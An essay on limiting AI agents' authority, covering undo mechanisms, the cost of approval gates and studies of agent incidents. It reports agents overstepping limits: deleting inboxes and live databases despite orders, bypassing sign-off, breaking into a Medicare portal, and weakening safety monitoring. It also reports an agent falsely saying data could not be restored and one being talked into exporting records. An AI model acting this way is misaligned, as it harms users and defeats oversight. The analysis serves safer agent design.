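Database engineers worked on these problems long before AI agents existed. Their basic tool is the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a bank's computer crashes after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the database restores the first account's balance. The database usually locks the records until the transaction ends, so that other programs can't use half-finished work. Locking works well for a transfer that takes milliseconds,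 but a travel booking may wait several minutes for the customer to choose, and the lock would stop anyone else from booking a seat on that flight in the meantime.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step T has a compensating step C that cancels its effects. The system guarantees that it will either complete every step,

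T1, T2, …, Tn

or, if it has to give up after step j, cancel the completed steps in reverse order:

T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

Suppose a traveller needs a flight (T1), a car (T2) and a hotel room (T3). The first two bookings succeed, but the hotel is full. The system cancels the car (C2) and then the flight (C1), so the sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. Alternatively, it could try to finish booking the trip, perhaps with another hotel.

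Cancelling a flight booking should reverse its effect without erasing later changes to the airline's records. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, a traveller's booking makes it 101, and another customer's makes it 102. The cancellation has to subtract one from the current figure, because restoring the old figure of 100 would also erase the other customer's reservation. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that this kind of correction, called compensation, leaves the records consistent, but not necessarily as they would have been if the action had never happened. For example, a customer who found the flight full before the cancellation may already have bought a ticket from another airline.

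The order of the steps also matters. The last step needs no compensation, because nothing after it can fail. The system should therefore book a non-refundable flight last. If the hotel is also non-refundable, no order is completely safe.

### When the confirmation never arrives

The system can choose the right compensating steps only if it has an accurate record of which bookings succeeded. Suppose the hotel accepts the booking, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the system treats the booking as failed, it may cancel the flight and leave the traveller with a room but no flight. If it tries again, it may book a second room.

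*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover when a remote service makes a change but its confirmation is lost. Agents performed each of 12 office tasks in pairs of runs, one normal and one with this fault. Across 2,880 pairs, they completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. When an agent could do the task normally, it recovered from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3 per cent of trials.

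A common remedy is to attach a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each request. A service that checks the keys does not act again if it receives the same one twice. Keys raised the recovery rate from 40 to 100 per cent on a subscription renewal and from 65 to 100 per cent on a wire transfer. But services checked the keys in only three of the 12 tasks, so duplicates still occurred in 45.4 per cent of all trials. Keys also failed when the fault occurred partway through a change with several parts.

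The main test used two small open models, so its exact rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents perform. However, Sah and colleagues found that commercial models show the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault. Part of the problem lies outside the model, since even a very capable agent cannot tell whether a payment went through unless it can check with the bank.

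### Checking the result instead of the plan

The developers of a travel site can write its cancellation steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so developers may not have written compensating steps for them. In *GoEX*, an early proposal for dealing with this, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to read the code that will produce it. Their software would let the agent act first and give the person a way to undo the result.

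GoEX offers two ways to undo actions on databases and files. In the first, a language model writes a reverse command for each action, and the software can test on a small mock database or a copy of the files whether that command cancels the action. In the second, the software relies on the database's own transactions or on Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. The second method gives a firmer guarantee, but it is slower and takes up more storage, and an open database transaction can make other users wait.

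For online services, GoEX keeps a list of actions and the commands that reverse them. If an action is not on the list, the model proposes a reverse command, and the software records whether that command worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the list themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed.

Some actions, such as sending an email, have no reverse command. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access. An agent asked to send a workplace chat message gets the credential for the chat service but not the one for the bank. The software chose the credential by searching the request for the service's name, which is a crude test. Patil and colleagues published the design and code but did not measure how often the undo worked.

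### Undo as an aid to the agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure the benefit of undo, using agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. STRATUS scores the severity of a fault as

severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service commitments + w3 × unhealthy machines

where the weights w1, w2 and w3 reflect how much each problem matters. Before each attempted repair, the software records the state of the system. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity at the end is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise, a simple program reverses them, starting with the most recent.

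The software waits until a repair is finished to judge it, because a good repair may make things worse for a while. For example, moving work off a faulty machine might raise the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. A bad repair might raise the severity from 15 to 30, and the software would then undo the repair to bring it back to 15. If undoing a repair always works, no series of attempts can leave the severity higher than it was at the start.

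STRATUS blocks any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with a reversible one. For instance, when the agent tries to delete a file, the software moves it to a backup area.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts and try again. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. The sample is small and the model is now old, but the difference is large. Undo helped because failed repairs often left the system being repaired harder to fix. The full version of STRATUS was slower, averaging 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

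The guarantee covers only what the severity score measures, and only after each attempt ends. Customers may still lose service while a bad repair is under way. STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that when several agents share a system, cancelling one agent's work must not undo another's. A single task may change files, a database and a web service, which may store old versions in different ways or not at all. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with its changes, so that the controlling software can find and reverse all of the task's changes.

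### 290 reports of file misuse

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, which show how often people could repair the damage. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting accounted for 44 per cent of those cases, deletion for 39 per cent and leaked secrets for 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached files outside the agent's project.

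Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases involved permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a permanent loss than a file they recovered in a minute, so the share of permanent losses is probably lower in ordinary use.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause, and many had more than one. The model contributed to 168, for example by deleting files it was supposed to archive. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is shorthand for that directory. Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218. Some of that software blocked one deletion command but allowed others with the same effect. Agents were poor at noticing the damage. In 68 per cent of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried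 on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. The agent sees its changes immediately, but the real files stay the same until the user commits those changes. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Staging changes this way cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads files in sensitive places. The agent cannot commit its own changes or approve its own requests.

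The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a command meant to tidy the code's formatting also deleted two documents. Claude saw the deletions in the list of changes, went back to the earlier snapshot and read the script.

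In the other three projects, Claude treated the damage as a normal part of the task. One script, for example, copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to commit or reject, but the researchers did not test whether people would have rejected them. A tired reviewer could commit a harmful change as easily as approve a harmful command.

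On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. The average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS. But YoloFS protects only files, so it cannot hold back an email or a change to an online database.

### What undo cannot reach

A firm can replace a leaked password so the old one no longer works, but it cannot take back what a thief has already copied. Leaked salary data is worse because the firm cannot replace it. The only reliable protection is to stop the agent from reading the information or sending it out.

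Other people may also act on a change before anyone reverses it. In their study of 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a gym's booking software and removed another member from a waiting list. The member had no connection to the agent or its user. When asked to undo the removal, the agent said it could not restore the member's place.

Backups can fail too if the agent can reach them. In another of the 695 incidents, a coding agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task in a test environment. It used a credential that had been issued for managing web domains but could also delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. It could not have deleted a copy kept in a separate account if it had no credential for that account.

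Zhong and colleagues point out that Git has a similar weakness. It keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite, and it doesn't track files that users have set it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones.

The record of what to undo also needs to survive a crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that GoEX and several later systems keep this record inside the software that runs the agent. In its tests, one agent system that kept its records in the same process as everything else lost every session in which a fault occurred.

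### Preparing the undo before granting permission

Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which the people affected had no effective way to repair the harm. In 22 of them, the system had little autonomy, and the problem was usually a statement it had generated. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days. In the other 20, the agent had more autonomy, and somebody had to reverse an action, which was possible only if the action had left intact whatever the reversal needed. One agent cleared a project's stored data with a command that bypassed the recycle bin and wiped an entire drive partition, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

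Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to build undo into the actions the agent may take, and cannot add it to the interface afterwards. Before a firm permits an agent to take an action, it should therefore work out how to reverse that action, decide who will keep the old version and for how long, and then try the reversal on a test copy.

The firm could replace the invoice assistant's delete command with one that moves invoices to an archive the assistant has no permission to empty. Changes to suppliers' bank details could stay in draft until the clerk commits them. The firm cannot count on reversing a payment to an unfamiliar account, so it has to check the account before sending the money.

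## How much usefulness does each limit cost?

Checking an account before paying takes time, and most other limits on an agent also have drawbacks. The agent waits for answers, a reviewer spends time giving them, and the reviewer refuses some actions that would have been harmless. The earlier rule for approval requests included those losses but left out the tasks that people never give the agent because the limits would make them impractical.

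### An eight-hour task with 40 approvals

Suppose an agent has eight hours of work to do, needs approval 40 times and can do nothing else while it waits. Waiting adds 40 minutes to the job if the reviewer answers each request in one minute, and 20 hours if each answer takes 30 minutes.

| Arrangement | Waiting | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | None | 8 hours |
| 40 approvals, answered in 1 minute | 40 minutes | 8 hours 40 minutes |
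| 40 approvals, answered in 30 minutes | 20 hours | 28 hours |
| 10 approvals, answered in 30 minutes | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| 40 approvals in four batches, each answered in 30 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours |

The slower reviewer is not necessarily more careful. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the most effective approval screen took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, 40 decisions take about 22 minutes, so the requests sit unread for most of the 20 hours. The quick reviewer is also interrupted every 13 minutes all day, which the table doesn't show.

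Wrongful refusals add up over a long task. If the reviewer refuses 2 per cent of good actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 40 good actions is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. At 8 per cent, the lowest rate among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, it is 96 per cent. A refusal delays the agent by a few minutes if it can find another route, but may stop the whole job if it can't.

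Tasks that nobody attempts are the hardest loss to measure, because they leave no record. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started a coding agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by 5 a.m. With manual approvals, a single request at 10:05 could have held up the work until morning. Anthropic published this account to promote auto mode, and it shows that the loss is real but not how common it is.

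### What the measurements show

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show a large drop in interruptions but a much smaller rise in output. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In the example above, that would reduce 40 approvals to four or five. If the reviewer takes 30 minutes per approval, the job would take about 10 hours instead of 28. Yet Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce only about 25 per cent more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). People may already have been answering prompts quickly, or something other than prompts may have been limiting their output.

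Even the 25 per cent may not be an effect of auto mode. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the figure or whom it compared the users with. People who choose a new tool often differ from those who don't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and found that early adopters of AI tools were nearly two standard deviations more productive before they adopted them.

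The estimated gain also depends on the method of comparison. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, adopting AI was associated with about 42 per cent more pull requests. The figure fell to about 22 per cent when they also compared those developers with their co-workers in the same months. Two stricter methods gave 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. A vendor's figure with no stated method could fall anywhere in such a range.

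Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant measured how much time reviewers spent. People who approved every action answered 18 prompts and spent an average of 142.1 seconds on them. Those who wrote standing rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts and spent 128.8 seconds, including the time to set up the rules. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with a 95 per cent interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6. Yan expects a clearer saving over more actions, since people write the rules only once.

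A third group, in which a model let routine actions through, spent 120.0 seconds on 10 prompts. That is 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 8 for people who approved everything. The model had probably removed the prompts that were quickest to answer, so counting prompts overstates the time saved. The third group completed 96.9 per cent of the actions the task required, compared with 94.1 per cent for the group that approved everything. Little work was therefore lost under either limit, at least over an 11-minute session with nobody waiting for a reply.

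### When human help improves the result

A person in the loop can also supply knowledge or abilities the agent lacks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built around this idea. The user and the agent edit a plan together before work starts. If the agent is buying a laptop charger and plans to search Amazon, the user can point out that only the manufacturer sells the official one. During the work, the user can take over the browser to pass a test that blocks automated visitors, then hand it back.

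The prototype's designers told it to interrupt people as little as possible. It asks for clarification or help only after its other components have failed. They chose this rule through informal testing because no data existed on when best to interrupt someone. The user can also run several tasks at once, so the person and the other agents can keep working while one task waits.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that studies of Magentic-UI and two similar systems found better performance with a person involved than with the agent working alone. In another study they cite, collaboration improved results for both real and simulated users, though it took more steps with simulated users. These gains come from steering and extra knowledge, and a person who only approves actions provides neither. The gains should also shrink as agents need less help.

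Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

### More code, and more waiting to merge it

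Letting an agent write code without approvals speeds up one stage of a longer process. Somebody still has to decide whether the code goes into the product.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for at least a 1.5-fold increase and possibly the full 2.1-fold increase, but the data could not separate the rest from the effects of other changes across the company.

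Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same author in the same month.

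The company therefore kept up mainly by letting work bypass human review. This gave its AI systems more authority, whether or not anyone saw it as a decision about authority. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure would not reflect undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, from written code to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased commits, the small units in which developers save their work, by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases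 by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores studied.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating AI output and human effort as complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure on which 0 means that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage in which the two count equally, that value gives

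output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what the AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited A raises it by only 26 per cent, while doubling both doubles it. If the estimate is right, a firm with plenty of AI-written code gains more from extra review capacity than from a faster agent.

The estimate comes from public software projects, and the comparison was not randomised. The new apps might be little used because they are poor or because users need time to find them. The model also doesn't show that human review must stay a bottleneck, since better automated checking could take over part of it. But a firm that removes approvals to save time should measure the time until the work is in use, rather than the time until the agent finishes.

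### What happens when the automation fails

Approvals also keep people involved in the work, which may help if they ever have to do it themselves. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a finding from their 2014 meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that varied how much of a person's task was automated. More automation improved performance while it worked but worsened people's performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

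The meta-analysis measured these links by rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after people had to take over. In the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing or taking an action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The analysis suggests that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

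The −0.90 figure calls for caution because not all six experiments included a breakdown, and the method ranked conditions by whether differences were statistically significant, regardless of their size. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

An advisory AI can go beyond analysis and choose an action without carrying it out. An invoice assistant that writes "pay this one" has chosen the action, even if it has no access to the bank. A firm that needs its clerk to be able to take over could have the assistant match documents and highlight the new account number, and let the clerk decide before seeing any recommendation. The firm has less reason to limit the assistant this way when the work can wait a day while somebody repairs the software. The meta-analysis found no level of automation that gave the benefits without any such drawback.

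Later tests have had mixed results. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs would come too close (a conflict). For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in each group. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many.

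Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and their performance after a failure did not get worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant had failed, while the software helping the crew still worked. They also object that the study measured awareness by whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

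That reply is persuasive for AI agents, where the main worry is that the agent itself will fail, but it leaves little evidence from experienced professionals on either side. Performance can also decline without a breakdown. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time as long as the agent is right.

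### How far authority should go

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes the most restrictive position and argues that risks to people grow with the control they hand over. Feng and colleagues, who cite it, list harms ranging from scams and leaked data to a gradual loss of skill, and note that it becomes harder to trace who is accountable. Mozannar and colleagues think people should stay involved even when agents are much more reliable, partly to settle ambiguities that nobody foresaw.

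Others would base an agent's authority on its performance. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex group in which its success rate passes a chosen threshold. Suppose the invoice assistant succeeds on 99.5 per cent of simple invoices, 97 per cent of those with partial deliveries and 80 per cent of disputed ones. It could handle the first two groups on its own if the threshold were 95 per cent, but only the simple invoices if it were 99 per cent.

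This works well for frequent, reversible tasks, because evidence accumulates quickly and mistakes do little harm, but it works badly when harm is rare and severe. In the earlier payment example, with $10,000 at stake, asking an attentive clerk was worthwhile if more than about one payment in 6,400 was harmful. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent's rate is below that, a firm would need roughly 19,200 (3 × 6,400) consecutive payments with no harmful ones. At 50 payments a day, that takes 384 working days, or about 18 months, and the firm will probably have changed the model by then. A clean record is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who has not tried yet.

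If an agent has a good record, a firm can reasonably give it more authority over drafts, searches and small payments to known accounts, but that record does not justify removing every outside limit. Some users of auto mode already decide how much to review based on the possible consequences. Vorwerck describes one engineer who checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and another who does not let the agent send messages to colleagues unreviewed.

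### Competitors that ask less often

Gwern argues on economic grounds that firms gain by removing the human step, so any firm that keeps approvals should expect pressure to drop them. In the example with slow answers, a rival without approvals finishes three and a half tasks in the time the firm takes to finish one. He and colleagues cite Shopify and Coinbase as companies that push staff in this direction. Shopify told all its staff that it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase fired engineers who had not adopted AI coding tools.

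Managers' metrics can add to the pressure to drop human review. The number of merged pull requests, for example, rises without review and does not fall until somebody notices the damage. Employees who find approvals too slow may also remove them on their own. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks altogether or told the software to stop asking about some commands.

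The competitive disadvantage of keeping approvals depends mostly on how long requests wait. If someone answers each request in one minute, the eight-hour task takes only about 8 per cent longer than it would without approvals. A firm that is falling behind its competitors can therefore assign someone to answer promptly, or drop the requests about trivial actions, before it gives up approval for consequential ones.

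## Do the limits hold once agents are in use?

Users can loosen an agent's limits through its settings, and many do as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this among users of Claude Code up to February, when the software still asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. The paper also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

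### More auto-approval and more interruptions

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks permission, in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

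Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were partly responsible for the rise.

Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11 per cent.

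In the data from other companies' agents, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. About 80 per cent of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

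A Claude model made these judgements, and researchers who checked them by hand found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the involvement figures as upper bounds, although some customers may review the work later in ways Anthropic cannot see.

The 0.8 per cent is only partly reassuring. It amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and an agent that makes 500 calls a day at that rate would do something irreversible four times a day. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The model also classified each call separately, so it could not detect a series of reversible steps that together did permanent harm.

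### Better-targeted or weaker supervision?

Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, intervening when something goes wrong. This would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. Data from its own staff provide some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

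People may instead stop supervising because nothing has gone wrong so far, and interrupt more often only because they give the agent harder work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who interrupts for these reasons is steering the work and may still miss a dangerous command.

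The averages also combine sessions that ran with and without auto-approval. For example, experienced users might auto-approve 40 per cent of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15 per cent of turns in the rest. If all sessions had the same number of turns, the average would be 9 per cent, as Anthropic found, even though nobody was supervising the auto-approved sessions.

The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect which users stay with the product. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

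Counting interventions cannot settle the question, because both a rise and a fall can be interpreted favourably. Anthropic takes fewer interventions by its staff as a sign of a better agent, and more interruptions by experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. A better test would measure interruptions only in auto-approved sessions and follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty. Researchers could also display a harmful command in some of those sessions without running it, and record whether the user interrupts before it would have finished. If experienced users caught more of these commands than beginners, that would be good evidence that their supervision is better targeted.

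Each reading is probably true of some people. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' scrutiny depends on the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, as it should, but also on trust and time pressure.

### Permission settings in June 2026

Anthropic reports that by June, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. The command-line option that does this is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

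In the same month, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and change files. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow every command for a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these broad ones.

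This is evidence for the less favourable reading. Someone who wanted to concentrate on risky actions would allow the safe commands and keep the prompts for the others, but a rule that allows every Python command removes the prompt for risky commands as well as safe ones. However, some of these people may run the agent in a sandbox, where a bad command can do little damage, and the settings data do not show how many.

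### A new default

Anthropic responded on 14 August by making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Large organisations still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too within about a month. On 22 October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week.

Under the new default, auto mode, software makes most of the decisions for people who had been approving each action. Auto mode would add a check for people who had been working without any, but Anthropic did not require them to use it. Anyone who had already chosen a different default kept it and saw at most a one-time prompt to switch. The change may therefore have had the least effect on people working without checks, who most needed one.

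Some companies used auto mode to get people who were bypassing permission checks to work with checks again. Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether, according to Anthropic's announcement. From mid-May, auto mode's checker blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of the company's sessions.

The October change is harder to assess because the safety data in the August announcement cover only Claude Code. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the work there can be harder to check. In its February study, Anthropic had cautioned that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. People no longer have that chance once an email to a customer has been sent.

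### Limits that were only instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway. It continued despite her repeated orders to stop, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes from her screenshots. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and end the program there. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

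The approval requirement in this case was an instruction in the conversation. Tom's Hardware explains that the large inbox filled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction. A permission rule enforced outside the agent would not have depended on its memory.

Yue had tested the agent first. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it won her trust by handling a test inbox well for weeks. But Ahmed (2026) notes in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the test inbox was small. The test therefore did not reproduce the conditions that caused the failure, and weeks of good behaviour in it were weak evidence of how the agent would handle the real inbox.

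Her stop commands, like her original instruction, worked only if the agent obeyed them. She might have stopped it from her phone if she could have revoked its access through her email account.

Replit's coding agent also ignored a written instruction. In July 2025 it deleted the live database of a company founder, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes during a freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself. The reversal succeeded because it did not depend on the agent's claim, which might have led Lemkin to give up on data that still existed.

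Even before the agent disobeyed the instruction, its permissions were too broad, because they let it change the live database while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, which he expected to prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also improved its restore tools and worked on a planning-only mode, which would let customers use the agent as an advisory AI during a freeze.

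### Approval gates that did not apply

An approval gate outside the agent can also fail if the agent can bypass it. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. Wang and colleagues describe how this access let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had in effect given the agent access that reflected the engineer's role and judgement, which the agent lacked.

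Approval gates sometimes fail to operate even for actions they cover. OpenAI required safeguards for its Operator agent even on small purchases, but when a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. In another case, a financial firm had no approval gate on its agent's exports of customer records. Someone persuaded the agent to export 45,000 records by phrasing the request as routine administration, and the firm's systems logged the export only after the data had left.

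None of these failures involved a tired reviewer. A firm with attentive reviewers and a good approval screen can still lose data because the request never reaches them.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

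Whatever limits OpenAI had placed on the agent did not keep it out of the portal. The portal's operators could not have refused an approval request or pressed a stop button, because they were not the agent's users. Their only protection was the portal's own security. This is a general weakness of approval gates, because requests go to the person who gave the agent its task even when the action affects somebody else.

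*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. Until then, the portal's operators could not act on what OpenAI knew. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) found evidence of delays within the Australian government too. In October, OpenAI also reported that its agents had sometimes weakened its safety monitoring, which they could not have done to a truly independent mechanism.

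### Twelve kinds of failure in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues looked for wider patterns in two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged as agentic, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and kept the 695 in which a deployed system had caused a failure or harm through its interaction with people.

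Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the cases, grouped similar failures and revised the groups more than sixteen times. This produced 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. To check that the categories were clear, both independently classified a fifth of the cases, and their agreement was good.

They also sorted the incidents by autonomy. In 453, the user took part in each of the system's contributions, and in the other 242, the system led the work. Many in the larger group involved chatbots, which would usually count as advisory AI. Eight of the 12 kinds of failure bear directly on limits to authority:

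| What went wrong | All incidents | User took part throughout | System led the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or restrict the system | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
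| Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the system or take over did not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| The user could not see what the system was doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

The other four were unclear sources of information (224), confusion over whether people were dealing with an AI or what its role was (88), gradual drift in behaviour (56) and unhealthy dependence (54).

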